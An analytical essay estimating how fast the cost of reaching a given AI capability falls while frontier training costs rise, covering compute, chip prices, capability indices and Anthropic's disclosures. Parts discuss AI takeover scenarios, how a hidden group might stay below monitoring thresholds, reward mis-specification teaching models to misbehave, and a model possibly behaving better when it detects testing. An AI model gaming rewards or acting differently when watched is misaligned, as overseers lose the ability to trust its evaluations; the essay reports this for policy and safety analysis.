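# The falling cost of a fixed AI capability and the rising cost of the frontier

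## Two costs: matching today's best AI and building tomorrow's

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system to any fixed level of ability falls each year, while the cost of training the most capable system in the world rises. A company may spend a hundred million dollars on a system that nobody else could have built at the time. A few years later, a much poorer laboratory can train an equally capable one for a small fraction of that amount, but by then the company has probably spent several times the original sum on something better. How fast these two costs change determines who can build powerful AI and how long after the leaders they can do so. It also affects a long-running dispute in AI safety over whether a small, little-known project could produce, without much warning, an AI able to take over the world.

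### What a training run is

Most of the systems here are large language models, programs that take in and produce text and increasingly operate other software. Such a model consists of many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values and are set by training. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because text that a model predicts well can be stored in little space, by recording only what the model failed to predict.

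Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes this stage, pretraining, from a later one, reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. From here on, "training run" means both stages together.

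All of this is arithmetic, and engineers measure the size of a run by counting the arithmetic. Their unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. The total for a run is its training compute, and it grows both with the number of parameters and with the amount of text. (FLOP is a total, like the litres of fuel burned on a journey. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a rate, and the two are easy to confuse.)

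A very large training run today takes about 10^26 operations (FLOP), a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than three thousand years to finish it. Ten thousand of these chips in parallel would need a little under four months, which is why training at this scale happens in data centres. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of an international scientific assessment.

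Developers pay for runs of this size because larger runs have, so far, produced better models. Across many kinds of AI, researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that link the computation used in training to the model's performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use "performance" only for a direct technical measure, such as the error in predicting the next word, and "capabilities" for what a model can do in the world, such as fixing a program. Performance improves smoothly with more computation, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to forecast.

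According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable ones at any given time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all. Making a good model takes more than compute. Pilz and colleagues note that a large training run is also a difficult engineering project that needs talented researchers, and their analysis assumes that the developer has enough training data.

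### Why one cost falls and the other rises

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts an investment of i dollars into operations and f_a converts those operations into performance p. Both conversions improve over time, so the same performance costs less.

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations that one dollar buys. For AI chips, it doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI finds slightly faster growth since 2023, at 49% a year. But price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to a new generation of chips.

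The other conversion is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given performance. Despite the name, better training data raises it, as do better model designs and training methods. In image recognition, the computation needed to classify a standard set of photographs (ImageNet) with 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

The two improvements multiply, so the cost of a fixed capability falls each year by the factor e = h × a, where h is the yearly growth factor of hardware price-performance and a is that of algorithmic efficiency. For image recognition, doubling every two years gives h of about 1.4 and halving every nine months gives a of about 2.5, so e should be roughly 3.6. Actual prices fell at nearly that speed. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training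 a classifier to 93% cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200 in four years, or about 3.8 a year. Similarly, OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Because better algorithms can substitute for extra chips, researchers often combine the two into one measure, effective compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the calculation with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. With 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10^26 operations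 to match the newer model. The efficiency gain is therefore 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or a little over three. Relative to 2025 algorithms, the newer model has an effective compute of 10^26, ten times its predecessor's, although it took only three times as many operations to train.

Nobody knows the real efficiency gain precisely. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold, so any forecast that uses it will change greatly depending on the value chosen.

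While these improvements make past frontier capabilities cheaper, the leading companies keep spending more to advance the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5 times a year. Chips also provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, though that figure covers only the years since 2023. Together, these rates should yield a little over five times as many operations each year, which fits the growth in computation fairly well. The companies' total computing bills are larger and also rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Those bills also cover experiments and running finished models for customers, so they overstate the cost of any single training run.

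Revenue helps pay for the increase. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. They describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing, which makes better AI. They leave open how long such growth can last. A group with no product to sell cannot fund its computing this way.

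### The argument about small projects

A decade or two ago, people who worried about AI often discussed a scenario associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A small team builds a system that uses very little computing power and improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. A superintelligent system figures things out much better and faster than people do in essentially every domain, and this one takes over before the world has time to prepare. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, still thinks something close to this is likely, but reports that the great majority of AI safety researchers now consider it extraordinarily improbable or already refuted.

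The argument that a small, hidden project is unlikely to cause a sudden takeover starts from cost. AI has advanced through ever larger training runs. If superintelligence also needs a very large run, only a few companies can pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest developers as planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. A project that large would also be hard to hide, since the biggest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt of power, about what a million American homes use. On this argument, the companies with the largest budgets deserve most of the attention.

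All of this depends on the "if", which Byrnes rejects. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, that a person could train from scratch on something like one gaming chip. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then do it. His main evidence is the human brain, which shows that a far more efficient way of learning exists. It doesn't show that anyone is close to finding it, and the cost trends for today's methods are little evidence either way.

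The falling cost of training raises an objection that applies even if Byrnes is wrong. A training run that only a few companies can afford this year will be affordable for many more buyers in a few years, and eventually for a small group. Heim and Pilz expect that many poorer groups will be able to reproduce a new capability soon after a large developer reaches it, even when the developer keeps its model to itself.

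The worry came up again in December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and many of them considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to matter. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. Even 10^26 operations is still far more than a small group can afford. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, but averages only 40% of that because chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data. The run would then take about 70 million chip-hours and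 cost about $140 million.

The usual reply to the objection is that by the time a small group can train a copy of today's best system, the leaders will have built much stronger ones. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help everyone who trains models, including the leaders. Pilz and colleagues describe an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given performance, and a "performance effect", which raises the performance each of them can reach. Suppose a leader spends a hundred times as much as a small group, and both use the same chips and algorithms. The leader's training run will stay a hundred times larger than the group's, however cheap computation becomes. If the leader's spending also grows 3.5-fold a year while the group's stays flat, the leader's run will be 350 times larger after one year and more than 1,200 times larger after two.

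Heim and Pilz acknowledge that the simple version of this reply assumes everyone has equal access to improvements and each developer's spending stays constant. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret, which strengthens the reply. The reply weakens if leaders publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, or if performance nears a level beyond which further progress is worth little. Heim and Pilz also don't treat a leader's advantage as protection against every danger. A company might use its stronger model to find and repair software flaws before others can use weaker models to exploit them, but in biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model does little to help defenders.

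The objection and the reply can both be right, because a small group may well get hold of today's best capabilities and still be far behind the frontier when it does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to let whoever holds it achieve complete world domination. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the surrounding world, so a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. A late arrival is much more alarming if a fixed level of capability is enough for such an advantage than if the advantage requires a lead over rivals.

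Estimating when a group could afford a given AI capability, and how far behind the leaders it would then be, takes five steps. The first is to specify the group and the capability it wants to match, for example a group with $5 million and a target training run of 10^26 operations. The second is to calculate what that run would cost at today's prices. The third is to project that cost forward as chips and algorithms improve, until it falls within the group's budget, and to project the leaders' spending over the same years. The fourth is to compare what the group could train at that date with what the leaders would have by then, which gives the group's lag. The fifth is to interpret the lag, since a system three years behind the frontier could be harmless or catastrophic, depending on the capability level at which danger begins.

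## Specifying the capability and the group

Estimating when somebody could afford "today's best AI" requires a test of whether a cheaper model has matched it. For example, a cheap new model might get the same exam score as the leading model but be unable to finish a day of programming work that the leading model can. The two models would be equal on the exam but years apart on programming, so the estimator has to choose a measure before calculating prices.

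### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The simplest measure of capability is the score on a single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. For years the usual choice was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 led in 2020 with 43.9%, GPT-4 had 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Near that ceiling, a large difference in ability changes the score by only a point or two. Someone relying on MMLU would conclude that anyone able to train GPT-4 had almost caught up with the models of two years later. Very hard benchmarks have the reverse problem, since weak and middling models all score about zero.

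Epoch AI's answer is to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above scores 88%. The slope reflects how widely the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty.

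Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a standard fitting program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores. Models did not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If one model has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another has scores on the medium and a hard one, the medium benchmark links them. To ensure enough of these links, they dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

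The fit determines only relative positions, so Ho and colleagues used the WinoGrande benchmark to set the zero point and the unit. The public index rescales their scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150 in Epoch AI's December 2025 table. One original unit equals about 24 points on the public index. The frontier gained about 0.55 units a year in the data, or about 13 points.

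The index has no ceiling as long as people keep adding harder benchmarks, which makes it much better than MMLU for tracking a capability over several years. Its main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A small group that trained its model for a single purpose, such as breaking into computers, might match the frontier at that task and still have an unimpressive index score.

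The spacing of the scale also depends partly on the method. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The top of the scale is the least certain, because few models have yet done well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, and Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty ranges.

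A definition of "the same capability" also has to include how much computation the model may use while answering. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better when they can reason at greater length. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16k thinking)* (2025) lists a score of 138 for that model with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one). The December 2025 table lists 141.6 with 64,000 tokens, though revisions to the index may explain part of the difference.

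### The length of task a model can finish

Index points mean little to most people, so researchers also use a more intuitive measure: the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Ho and colleagues found that it tracks their capability numbers closely (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), with

task length = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58),

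in minutes. GPT-4o, at 1.77 units, comes out at about 7 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, at about three hours. Each additional unit multiplies the task length by 40.

A model that succeeds half the time at three-hour tasks may be good enough for writing code that somebody will check, but useless for an operation that allows only one attempt. The blog post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the short tasks in the best-known test tend to be easy ones, such as a web search, while the long ones demand specialised knowledge and harder problem-solving. A rise in task length therefore reflects both persistence and expertise. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

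The close fit between task length and the index is weaker confirmation than it looks because, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so two measures built that way can share an error. Both show progress speeding up in 2024, which the post suggests could be a shared artefact. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, so the choice of measure affects the apparent speed of progress as well as its level.

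### Loss, and the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Pretraining loss seems to avoid these problems. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. To calculate it, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and one quarter contributes 1.39, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity.

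Loss is useful for estimating cost because scaling laws translate a target loss fairly directly into a number of operations. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and published OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes these figures as covering 13 models tested on unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's curve and an argument against relying on loss alone. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduces both companies' numbers, along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index.

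| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score (Anthropic's version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scores more than ten points above the first. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart with almost no difference in loss. Most of that gap came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after loss is measured. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

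These index scores are Anthropic's own. *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the organisation, warns that Anthropic relies mostly on internal benchmarks and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The public index still shows the same pattern. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4.5 scores 137, with a range from 131 to 139, and o3 scores 147, with a range from 144 to 149, so the ranges don't overlap. The Sonnet models score 130, 134 and 142 on the public index, though the second model's range is wide enough that its gain over the first could be noise.

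The mismatch persists in newer models. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an index score of 175.8. Claude Opus 5.5, released a month later, had a worse loss (0.243) but a better score (177.4).

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum. A group trying to imitate o3 cheaply may therefore match its loss but build only the equivalent of GPT-4o. The two models are about 18 points apart on the public index, which is more than a year of frontier progress at 13 points a year.

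Comparing one developer with another is harder still. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so although Anthropic's losses are about a third the size of OpenAI's, this doesn't mean its models are three times better. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A small group couldn't find out whether it had matched OpenAI's loss, because it has no access to the private code OpenAI tests on. Loss is also easy to distort. Kaplan notes that developers could make the loss look worse by changing how they end pretraining or what they train the model to predict, at almost no commercial cost, because customers pay for the finished product.

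Cotra and Denain fit two straight lines to OpenAI's curve and find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. The capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. Some of the bend in the curve may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern about an artefact, which thezvi doubts, and a possible failure to correct for OpenAI's switch to a new way of splitting text into tokens. OpenAI also concedes that the test text was a small sample. If the bend is real, defining capability by loss would show much faster progress in 2026 than defining it by the index.

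The safest target is therefore the index score of a finished model, with a stated allowance for reasoning, plus a direct test of whatever ability would make the model dangerous. Loss still helps connect that target to an amount of computation. In the running example, the target has to be the index score that a training run of 10^26 operations achieves with the best methods of late 2026, including reinforcement learning, because the number of operations is not itself a capability. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that this target is at the frontier.

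### Who is trying to match it

"A small group", like "the same capability", is vague until the estimator specifies the group's budget, staff, access to chips and need for secrecy. The table uses the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour and an average of 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and also assumes that each group spends its entire budget on one 100-day run. The state's $10 billion budget is only an illustration.

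| Group | Operations it could buy | Compared with 10^26 | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million team | 3.6 × 10^24 | 28 times too few | 1,000 |
| $500 million start-up | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 times as many | 100,000 |
| State with $10 billion | 7.2 × 10^27 | 72 times as many | 2 million |

No real group could spend its whole budget on one run. If the $5 million team employs ten people for a year at $300,000 each, it has $2 million left for computing, and the cost of the target run must fall 70-fold instead of 28-fold before the team can afford it. Experiments, synthetic training data and failed attempts would use up more of the budget. An estimator should therefore use the budget for the final run, which may be much smaller than the organisation's total budget.

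With 29,000 chips for 100 days, the start-up could do the $140 million run now and have $360 million left for everything else. It may be held back by a lack of staff who know how to do it, particularly in reinforcement learning, the stage that produced the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for that stage, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to behave badly to raise its score. Money matters even less for a state, which may be unable to obtain two million advanced chips at any price. A further fall in the price of computing would do little to change that.

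A shortage of money could also affect what kind of system a group builds. The cheapest way to get a high index score may be to take a small pretrained model and apply very heavy reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that this combination is less safe. When Anthropic audited four of its recent models for misaligned behaviour, scores fell steadily with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Claude Fable 5.2 (lower is better). This evidence is preliminary, since Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

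Secrecy is harder for some of the three groups than for others. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for treating a model as frontier AI. The $5 million team's largest possible run would fall far below that, and below the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026, so the team could stay hidden without breaking either law. A start-up that wanted to stay hidden would have to give up customers and open recruitment, and probably most of its investors. It could make its cluster less conspicuous by using fewer chips and training more slowly. With 7,000 chips, the 10^26 run would take about 400 days, which would give the leaders an extra 300 days to move ahead. A state can exempt its own project from disclosure laws and put the chips on a military site, but it would still have to acquire them without attracting attention.

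## Pricing a frontier training run and the chips it needs

Three quantities set the price of a training run: the number of operations, the number of useful operations a chip performs in an hour, and the cost of an hour on that chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combine them in one formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

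Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the chip's maker advertises. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

### From operations to dollars

The running example needs 10^26 operations. Its imaginary chip closely resembles Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15. At 40% utilisation, a chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. The run therefore takes 69.4 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour.

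A group without the 29,000 chips needed for a 100-day run could train for longer on fewer. If the run is too long, though, a rival that starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months, which would require about 10,600 chips. Leading developers have been moving towards that limit, lengthening their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

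By late 2026, $2 an hour was too low a price for renting an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, transactions with specialised chip-rental companies averaged $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53. A month earlier, the trading platform Ornn had quoted $3.28, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. For one-year contracts, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the same kind of contract at about $3 in 2023.

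| Date | H100 price per hour | Kind of price | Cost of the 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $3.00 | One-year contract | $208 million |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | $118 million |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | $163 million |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Trading platform | $228 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions | $190 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised offers | $245 million |

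The transaction price is the best of these for late 2026, because it records what customers paid. Using it raises the cost in the example from $139 million to $190 million. A very large customer would probably pay less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid the equivalent of about $1.95 per H100-hour in 2024, partly because of multi-year discounts and cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. A small group renting chips for a few months would get no such discount and might pay closer to the advertised price.

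Utilisation can change the estimated cost even more than the rent does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, though they are pricing runs on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the text but use 1–10% in their simulation. Utilisation is lower there because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which keeps a chip less busy than learning from them.

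Suppose half of the 10^26 operations go to pretraining at 40% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10%. The first half takes 35 million chip-hours and the second takes 139 million. At $2.74 an hour, the run costs $476 million, compared with $190 million if all the operations ran at 40% utilisation.

Lower precision reduces the cost. An H100 can perform almost exactly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the group could train entirely in 8 bits at 40% utilisation, it would pay about $95 million. A cost estimate based only on the number of operations could therefore easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. The remaining calculations assume 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, so they start from a late-2026 price of $190 million.

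### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026 attracted a lot of attention. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the computation behind Claude. Most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same figure to Kaplan. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

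So 10^26 operations is a realistic, perhaps generous, target for the running example. At the late-2026 price, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $57 million to train. Anthropic's bill was probably lower, since it trains partly on Amazon's and Google's chips.

The disclosure also shows how far off outside estimates can be. Nesov, who replied to backslashN on LessWrong, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series began with a run of 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations on about 50,000 H100s' worth of hardware. This was a careful guess based on Anthropic's prices and likely profit, but the number of operations was still probably at least three times too high. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the hardware estimate to about 25,000 H100s' worth.

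Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish named the models that took more than 10^26 operations. Nesov suspects that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, did, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Several earlier Opus models probably took fewer. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, Nesov's hypothetical figure, its final run would cost about $570 million at the late-2026 price. Matching the best Claude model on sale may therefore require a budget several times larger than the running example's.

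The statements also cover only released models. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 notes that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Training the November model could have taken more than 10^26 operations without contradicting Anthropic's statements.

A limit of 10^26 operations also doesn't distinguish between 8-bit and 16-bit operations, although an 8-bit operation costs about half as much on an H100. Nesov now guesses, based on prices, that Anthropic used 16-bit precision for the Opus 4 series.

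The total cost given for training a model may also leave out the cost of a larger model that helped train it. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, in this case Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could have been cheap to train only because Anthropic had already paid for Mythos 5. A small group would need another source of outputs to train on.

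It is unclear how far the disclosure applies to other companies. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but can't see their figures. A frontier model from OpenAI or Google may have taken considerably more than 10^26 operations.

### The rest of the development bill

Before a model's final training run, a company spends money testing ideas in smaller runs, generating synthetic training data, and training models that fail or never reach customers. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on model development goes to the final runs.

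They took total research computing for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from documents that both companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They then used the cost formula to price the companies' released models, drawing utilisation and rent at random 50,000 times to see how much uncertainty in those two values affected the results. OpenAI's figures come from Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

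| Company | Spending on research computing | Share that went to final runs | Research computing per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

Applying these ratios to the $190 million run gives a total computing bill between $840 million and $2 billion. That is roughly what it costs to run a laboratory that produces models of this size. It probably overstates the cost of copying a single model, because a company's research budget also supports other models and research that may not be useful for years.

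A group that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can read their publications, study their models' behaviour, or simply know that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai also trails the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

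MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because it still counts the research behind them. Three companies are too few to establish how much a follower saves. Stock market listings by the larger developers may provide more data. Anthropic has also begun to publish how it allocates its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

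These are all shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers have to find out why. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

Staff add to the cost of computing, by a little over a third at both Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing over the first three quarters. The ratio would be much higher at the $5 million team, which has only $2 million left for computing after paying its staff.

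The size of the final run this team could afford depends heavily on how much of the $2 million it needs for experiments. If it could put all $5 million into the run, the $190 million price would have to fall 38-fold. With the $2 million left after paying staff, the price would have to fall 95-fold. If the team also had to spend as much on experiments per dollar of final training as MiniMax, only $450,000 would remain for the final run, and the price would have to fall about 420-fold. With OpenAI's ratio, the price would have to fall nearly 1,000-fold.

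The team's real figure is probably between 95 and 420 if the team is copying methods that others have already worked out. The figure could be higher if the leaders keep those methods secret.

Buying the 10,600 H100s for a nine-month run would cost about $275 million, at the 2025 price of about $26,000 each. If the chips last four years and never sit idle, each costs 74 cents an hour, and the run uses up about $52 million of their value. This excludes servers, networking, buildings and electricity, which can add substantially to the cost. For this reason Epoch AI, in another comparison of chip prices, assigns each chip an eighth of the cost of an eight-chip server.

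A company that already owns a cluster could reasonably put the run's chip cost at $52 million. A new group would first have to raise the full $275 million, so the rental price is the relevant one for a group with little money.

### How fast hardware gets cheaper

Epoch AI estimated h, the yearly growth factor of hardware price-performance, from data on chip sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, its researchers added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. Widely sold chips therefore count for more than rare ones. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters grows by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

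Much of this growth came from the move to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, while chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. Three years of data with only one big change of generation are weak evidence about the next five years.

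Longer records suggest that performance per dollar has grown at a similar or slightly slower rate. In Epoch AI's older dataset, it doubled every 2.46 years (33% a year) for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years (40% a year) for those used in machine learning. But Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is again a growth rate of 49% a year over nine years.

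Epoch AI's method could make progress look faster than it is for a small group. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI counts those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would pay. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100.

But Nvidia's chips alone show nearly the same trend. The H100 at its early-2023 price scores 0.80 on Epoch AI's scale, and the GB300 at the end of 2025 scores 2.33. Performance per dollar therefore grew by about 47% a year between the two. The scale uses advertised peak speeds, so this figure excludes any change in utilisation.

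Epoch AI's score for a chip excludes gains from lower precision, because it is the chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at 16 bits and 1.98 × 10^15 at 8 bits, so its score is about 1.58 × 10^16 in both formats. Switching from 16 bits to 8 can halve the cost of training, but it doesn't change the score. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* also treats gains from number formats, and from specialised circuits called tensor cores, as additions to the basic trend in chip speed.

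If a group moved from 16 to 8 bits over three years, the doubling in speed would add about 26% a year and raise its effective h from 1.49 to about 1.88. The gain could be larger on newer hardware. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while older chips were only twice as fast.

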